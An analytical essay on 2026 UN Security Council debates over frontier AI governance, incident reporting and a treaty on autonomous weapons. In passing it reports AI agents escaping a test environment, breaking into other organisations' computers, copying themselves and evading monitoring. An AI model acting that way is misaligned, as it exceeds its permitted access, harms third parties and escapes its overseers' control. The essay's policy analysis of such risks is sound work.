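Bengio named the same three threats as in 2025: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. His proposals were firmer this time and included licences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. He also asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

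Licensing would shift the burden of proof to the company, which would have to convince an authority that a system is safe enough before releasing it, as a drug manufacturer does with a new medicine. Without licensing, a company can usually release a system unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. The difference matters a great deal when nobody is sure whether a system is safe, because a company that needs a licence would have to delay the release.

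The agents in the July incident escaped during an internal evaluation, so a licence that companies needed only to sell a product would not have covered them. A useful licence would also have to cover training and internal use. It would need to work across borders as well, or developers could move to the most lenient country.

Altman said that companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He also called for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. His rule resembles a licensing requirement, but without a licensing authority. If each company judges its own evidence, the rule is effectively a voluntary commitment, and companies can misjudge their own safety. OpenAI, for example, presumably thought its test environments were secure before July.

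Amodei proposed a more diplomatic plan that began with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to assess frontier systems and verify each other's commitments.

States could probably agree on Amodei's ban because it would repeat what they have already accepted. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from developing such weapons since 1975, with or without AI, and resolution 1540 requires states to stop private groups from doing so. The ban would become valuable if it also required developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons and to fix or withhold those that do. The convention has no system of inspections, so Amodei's ideas on verification are more important than the ban, and harder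 to negotiate.

Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, said that companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely behind closed doors. He warned of an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. Like Yejin Choi in 2025, he wanted capable AI to be more widely available, in his case through open-source tools. The meeting's chairman compared AI to HAL, while Delangue criticised science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person.

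### How incident reporting could work

All four briefers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared mechanism. Altman wanted fast and accurate reports, a way to classify them, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other. Amodei suggested notifications of incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share "full agent traces", the complete records of what their agents did.

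A definition that covered only serious harm would miss an agent that leaves its test environment without affecting anything else, and other developers need that kind of warning. But there would be far more reports than anyone could read if every disobeyed instruction counted. A reasonable compromise would cover AI that enters computers without permission, copies itself, evades monitoring or gives substantial help with a weapon, whether or not it does any damage.

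If an AI agent built in one country broke into a hospital network in another, the hospital would see an intruder but could not tell that it was an AI. The developer would see strange entries in its logs but would not know whose computers the agent had reached. A shared reporting office could match the hospital's intrusion to the developer's logs. Within hours, the developer would send its own government a short notice stating which system was involved, when the trouble began, which addresses the agent contacted, whether copies were still running and whom to call to stop them. The government would grade the incident's severity and pass anything serious to the countries affected. The full trace could follow later, once investigators had time to examine it.

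A deadline of 72 hours, which European law sets for reporting many data breaches, would be too slow for a first notice. At the average pace of the July incident, the agents would have taken

17,600 × 3 ÷ 5 = 10,560 actions

in that time, even if OpenAI had noticed them at once.

The traces would help defenders more than any summary could, but the trace of a successful break-in also shows how to repeat it and may contain passwords or patients' records. Investigators could see it first, and other security teams could see it after the victim had repaired the weakness.

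Companies would also need a reason to report incidents. A developer that admits its agent hacked a hospital risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so under a voluntary system, companies that report honestly might look more dangerous than those that don't. Aviation regulators partly avoid this problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. Governments could offer similar protection to AI developers that report near misses, and heavily fine those that conceal incidents.

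States have set an encouraging precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a treaty that requires them to notify others of a nuclear accident that could send significant radiation across a border. Cold War rivals accepted it, partly because it did not limit anyone's reactors. But radiation from a hidden accident sets off detectors abroad, as it did in Sweden in 1986. An AI intrusion may leave no comparable sign of its origin, which makes governments more tempted to conceal it.

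Before Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China had discussed a similar "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). By October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. An exchange of warnings between the two leading AI powers could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but Australia would not have learned about its database any sooner under such an arrangement.

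### What the companies stand to gain

Altman and Amodei favour rules that their companies could meet more easily than a university or startup could. One international standard would also be cheaper to comply with than dozens of national ones, and a company that had passed an official test would be in a stronger position if somebody sued it.

Common rules would bind competitors too. A company that delays a product for six months of extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a sincere chief executive has a reason to want the same delay for everyone. Bengio was impatient with this argument. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, calling the race "the product of choices" by the companies.

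Both sides have a point. Any of these companies could slow down now, since nobody forces it to build the next system. But if only one did, the others would probably continue, and the world would be only slightly safer. This is a reason for governments to set common limits, but a weak excuse for companies to do nothing until they do.

The ban on AI-designed biological weapons would also affect the companies differently. OpenAI and Anthropic run their leading models on computers they control and can refuse dangerous requests. Developers who publish their models lose this control because users can retrain the models. If governments enforced the ban strictly, developers might have to withdraw some open models, which would hurt Hugging Face. Delangue's preference for open-source tools and published traces suits his company as much as tests and standards suit OpenAI and Anthropic.

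Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. A chief executive who says a product could endanger humanity is also saying that it is extremely powerful. Bengio replied that the behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had confirmed it. It is also hard to see what OpenAI gained commercially from agents that broke into another company.

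A rule that benefits a company may still be a good rule, and the two company heads asked governments to take decisions away from them. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important ones, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But accounts of the meeting do not mention either of them asking for a pause or a fixed limit on the size of training runs, the rules that would cost their companies most.

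### The great powers a year later

Every permanent member except France had set out a position in Lee's debate, so readers can see how a year of faster AI progress and break-ins by AI agents had changed those positions.

| Issue | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States: international rules | No centralised control by any international body | No global regulator; governments share best practice |
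| United States: extreme risks | Dismissed "existential risks" | Spoke of superintelligence but saw no reason to pause |
| China: the UN's part | "Indispensable" role for the Council | UN as the main channel |
| China: technology trade | Against decoupling and barriers | Against exclusive blocs; countries choose their own suppliers |
| Russia: forum | The UN, but not the Council | Inclusive talks between governments, by consensus |
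| Russia: controls | Developers obey national laws | Each state decides its own controls |
| United Kingdom | Societies should become resilient | One set of global safety standards |

Britain had moved furthest. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents. Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia and works by consensus, so Miliband would face much the same disagreements there as in the Council. But its leaders meet regularly, and economic standards are closer to its usual work than to the Council's.

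Michael Kratsios again spoke for the United States, and his policy had hardly changed. He said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that worries about control were no reason to pause. He wanted governments to build up their own expertise and institutions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. But he was one of the few speakers to use the word "superintelligence", which Donald Trump had used the day before. It is harder for a government to reject common rules consistently when it announces that superintelligence is on its way than when it considers extreme AI risks imaginary.

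Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks began with human control over what AI does, but that each state should choose its own controls. He also insisted that talks be between governments, perhaps as a complaint about a meeting at which three of the four briefers ran companies. Press accounts do not show him repeating Russia's old objection that AI is not the Council's business, though reporters may have left it out.

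Russia and the United States had moved closer on one point, since both wanted controls on AI to remain national. In 2025 they probably could not have agreed on a text. Both might now accept one saying that every state regulates AI as it sees fit, but such a text would not help much. Australia, for example, could punish a break-in under its own law, but its officials could not have inspected OpenAI's test environments before it happened.

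China's ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated much of what China had said in 2025 about trade and developing countries. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xinhua reported that he asked states to be careful with military AI and to make sure that humans always have the final decision. He also called for emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address both risks that arise from AI itself and their wider effects. This was more specific than China's earlier remarks on safety and fit well with what the four briefers had said about incidents. Fu also promoted China's own institution alongside the UN by inviting more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

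Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House the next day. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. Altman, who had asked the Council for democratic decisions about AI, attended the dinner with other technology executives.

### No text on AI, but one on terrorism

Accounts of the French meeting mention speeches and proposals but no resolution or presidential statement, so the Council appears to have adopted neither. This is unsurprising given the American position. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, said the UN was "not in the driver's seat" of global discussions on AI but that nobody had thrown it out of the car yet.

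Twelve days earlier, France had secured a Council text on terrorism. On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, the Council met and issued its planned presidential statement. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), Council members expressed deep concern about terrorists' growing use of new technologies, particularly the internet and drones. They asked states to cooperate against such uses and recognised that technology could also help counter terrorism.

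It is less clear whether the statement names AI. Xinhua's summary does not mention it. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a sentence that lists artificial intelligence with drones, satellites and social media, but calls the document a press statement. The sentence is about what the Council "must" do, and sounds more like a speaker's summary than the formal language of a presidential statement. Negotiators had reportedly argued over the wording on new technology, so they may have settled on a general phrase that covers AI without naming it, as the Council did in its October 2024 statement on science.

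The Council had unanimously adopted a presidential statement on terrorism in 2025 that dealt largely with Africa, as United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Presidential Statement Reaffirming that Acts of Terrorism Constitute among* (2025) records. News reports before the meeting were wrong, or at least needed qualifying, when they called this statement the Council's first on terrorism in five years. Agreement on terrorism is less unusual than it seemed. The American ambassador, Mike Walz, told the meeting that condemning terrorism was "one of those few things we all do together".

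## November 2026: autonomous weapons and a new open debate

Guterres's call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems by 2026 was the most specific demand in Lee's debate. The countries that could have agreed to such a treaty ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without committing to one. Three days later, Guterres repeated his call at another Security Council open debate.

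It is not entirely clear what the deadline was for. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations, but also mentions Guterres's hope for a binding deal that year. In July 2023 he had asked states to conclude the treaty by 2026. They have plainly missed that deadline, and they seem to have missed the one for launching negotiations too, since Guterres was still asking them to do so after the Geneva conference.

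### The expert group in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states. Its restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the countries that accept it.

A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons like this precedent because governments gave up a weapon before armies had used it widely, and without inspectors to check compliance. But blinding lasers were much less useful to armies than drones that can keep attacking after the enemy jams their radio link.

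The convention's members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Two years later they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all members and consists largely of diplomats who speak for their governments. It has met at least twice a year since, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In 2023 the members told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument", or what an agreement might contain, without prejudging whether it would be binding.

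The group works by consensus, so any of the 128 countries in Geneva can block a decision, whereas only five can veto a resolution in the Security Council. This means that the most heavily armed countries have at least tolerated any text that passes, but also that the least willing country determines how fast the talks move. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the group's draft, opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government can therefore accept one paragraph and later withdraw its support because of a dispute over another.

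By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed to describe autonomous weapons as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A system must be able to do all three to fit this description. A drone that finds a target by itself but waits for a person's approval before engaging it would not fit, and neither would software that compiles lists of targets for officers. Even a strict treaty based on this wording would not cover the use of AI in Gaza that Brazil and Malaysia had complained about in the Council.

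Support for negotiations grew quickly. At the group's September 2025 session, shortly before Lee's debate, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, when a group of African states joined them. By August, 66 of these states were members of the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That was just over half of the convention's 128 members, which would have been enough if they decided by majority.

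The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting. The decision on what to do next then passed to the Review Conference, which members hold about every five years to review the convention.

### Banning some weapons and regulating others

Most supporters of a treaty want a "two-tier" approach, which Guterres also proposed in 2023. States would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of war, and regulate the others.

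For example, suppose an army releases a drone over a town for a day, programmed to attack anyone who seems to be carrying a gun. Its software cannot tell a soldier from a farmer with a hunting rifle, or recognise that a wounded fighter is trying to surrender. The people who launched it do not know whom it will attack, or where. This drone would belong in the banned tier.

An interceptor that protects a power station from attack drones would belong in the regulated tier. It may have to act within seconds, and its targets are machines. The rules could require its operators to use it only against certain types of target, in airspace closed to civilian aircraft, and during the hours when they expect an attack. They could also require a person to watch the system and be able to switch it off.

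Many weapons are harder to classify. Using a drone that recognises tanks by their shape might be lawful over an empty stretch of the front, but not in a town where a tank is parked next to a school. A treaty would therefore need rules on where and how armies use such weapons, as well as a list of forbidden machines.

Weapons in the first tier are already illegal because they cannot comply with the law of war. But each government judges its own weapons, and an agreed description of what is forbidden would make it harder to approve an illegal one.

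There is also a deeper disagreement about which autonomous weapons to ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban all those that target people, however accurate they are. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds said that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm was not something "you can fix with better technology", according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A government that cares only about compliance with the law could allow an autonomous weapon to be used against soldiers once the weapon made few enough mistakes, but the ICRC would still want it banned.

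### The decision of 21 November

Before the Review Conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for these weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026). The ICRC had asked for a binding text within a year.

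Russia delayed the start of the conference by objecting to its agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years discussing voluntary guidelines. After a week of talks, diplomats announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning. The convention's members would "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028, without deciding now whether it would be binding.

| | Time allowed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
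| ICRC's request | One year | Yes |
| American proposal | Five years | No |
| Geneva decision | Two years | Undecided |

The two-year timetable is closer to what the ICRC wanted than to the American proposal. But states again left open the question of a binding agreement, as they had in 2023. The main progress is that they are now supposed to write rules rather than collect elements that rules might contain. They still need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028, as either could in 2026.

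Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Campaigners were harsher, and one called it a "nothing burger".

Russia and the United States had reasons to resist a new protocol even though neither would have to join it. A treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for countries that stay outside it, and allies that join may refuse to help use it. There are also serious military reasons for reluctance. Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones, and neither will want to give up autonomy as a way around jamming while the other may keep it. Compliance would be hard to check, because a single software setting may determine whether a drone needs human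 permission to attack.

The law of war has never depended entirely on inspections, though. The ban on blinding lasers has none, and soldiers can be punished for killing prisoners even though nobody inspects armies in advance to prevent it. A treaty without inspections would be weaker than one with them, but it would still give courts, officers and manufacturers a clearer rule.

The UN attributed 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, NPR reported, though people still controlled those drones remotely. The figure shows how destructive cheap drones are even without full autonomy, but it is much weaker evidence of what a ban on autonomous drones would prevent. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had been used in conflict zones, but not on a large scale. This limited use is a good reason to agree on rules soon, because armies give up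 weapons more readily before they depend on them.

AI could also change a lot in two years. If AI agents keep improving at the pace the UN's Scientific Panel estimated, they could handle software tasks 11 to 64 times as large by the new deadline. Weapons will not improve at the same rate, since they also need sensors, batteries and factories. But the states writing the rules can't assume that drones in 2028 will resemble today's.

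The roughly 100 countries that wanted a treaty could also write one outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the convention had produced too little. In 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days.

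A treaty made in this way could be strict, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, and that can weaken a treaty over time. Latvia left the landmine treaty in December 2025 because it feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia could put its neighbours in the same position, so there is a case for giving the Geneva talks another two years. That case will be much weaker if the talks end in 2028 with another extension.

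### The Council and the missed deadline

The missed deadline counts only slightly against the Security Council, which was not negotiating the treaty and had no authority over the conference. The Council could not easily have imposed its own ban either, because the two main obstacles, the United States and Russia, can veto its resolutions just as they can block consensus in Geneva. Moving the talks to the Council would have given fewer countries a say without removing either obstacle.

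The Council, whose job includes planning the regulation of armaments, could still have urged the convention's members to finish their work, or at least affirmed that people must decide on the use of force. No member appears to have proposed such a text after Lee's debate. A draft would probably have failed, but it would have made the United States and Russia explain which part they could not accept.

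The case against individual members is stronger. The American and Russian governments heard Guterres's appeal in the Council in September 2025 and opposed binding rules in Geneva fourteen months later. Panama, which also held a Council seat, was among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. Support among other countries grew between the two meetings, but the largest recorded increase came during the experts' session in March 2026, and the debate probably had little to do with that increase.

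### Latvia's open debate

In September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, told Lee's debate that her country would "bring this matter forward as an urgent issue of peace and security" once it joined the Council, according to the United Nations transcript. Latvia held the Council presidency for the first time in November 2026. Braže named new technologies, including AI, unmanned systems and robotics, as the presidency's second priority after the defence of international law. Baltic Takes' *“Time of empires is over,” says Latvia* (2026) reports her view that existing international organisations could not keep up with these technologies and needed to modernise rapidly.

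Latvia kept the promise on 24 November with an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Like Lee, President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired the debate himself, according to the Chancery of the President of Latvia's *TIEŠRAIDE* (2026). The subject was wider than that of Lee's debate, covering drones and other technology as well as AI. An open debate on 29 October, covered by Global Issues, also went beyond AI, to how cheap drones, autonomous vessels and cyberattacks threaten shipping. Counting the French meeting in September, the Council had held high-profile meetings on AI or related technology three months in a row.

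Russia complained in 2025 that AI was too "generic" for the Council. An advantage of the wider subject is that this would be hard to say about drones attacking ships. The disadvantage is that a discussion about drones can leave out AI in company laboratories.

Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, described three risks. The first was AI on the battlefield. He said algorithms increasingly shaped decisions about who lives and dies, and he called the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems a recipe for catastrophe. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he told the ambassadors, according to Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026).

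The second was disinformation, which matters for mediation because warring sides that dispute basic facts will struggle to make peace. Guterres wanted technology companies to detect campaigns that incite violence. He also wanted people to meet in person to calm tensions and rebuild trust, which is sensible because removing a forged video does not make the two sides trust each other.

The third was an uncontrolled race driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states. Guterres had mentioned competition for energy, water and minerals in 2025, but he now made the race itself one of his main concerns. Xinhua reported that he wanted AI companies to be held accountable, like makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants. He also asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

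The three risks did not include loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers that summer and Bengio had described their behaviour to the Council two months earlier. Guterres also requested common methods for testing frontier AI, which would help with loss of control. He told the Council that it had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilising the world. This was more than he had asked of it in 2025, but he still gave it no specific task.

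China's Fu Cong used language close to Lee's. He said that technology could serve peace or aggravate conflict, depending on whether people used and governed it responsibly, and that AI must always remain under human control. He again opposed technology barriers and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance. His most relevant point for a debate on resolving conflicts, as reported by Xinhua, was that technology has greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it, so governments need to show more restraint and leave room for diplomacy.

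Restraint is easier if both sides can safely wait. A government that expects its rival's drones within minutes may think waiting is too risky. Fu's advice would therefore be more useful if combined with practical arrangements, such as a hotline between commanders or an agreement not to let software order retaliation.

The Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, called for human oversight when armies use AI and said that AI tools and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises. "Oversight" is looser than "control", since it can mean that a person supervises a weapon without approving each attack. China and India could probably both accept a general statement that people remain responsible for the use of force, but that would not settle how much a person must do before a drone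 may fire.

Accounts of the debate mention no resolution or presidential statement. The more lasting result of Latvia's presidency may be the Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security, which Latvia set up with Greece and which first met on 18 November. Security Council Report had suggested such a group in March. The group cannot make decisions for the Council, but it can bring in specialists and keep meeting whichever country holds the presidency. Greece's term on the Council ends on 31 December 2026 and Latvia's a year later, so other members will need to take it over.
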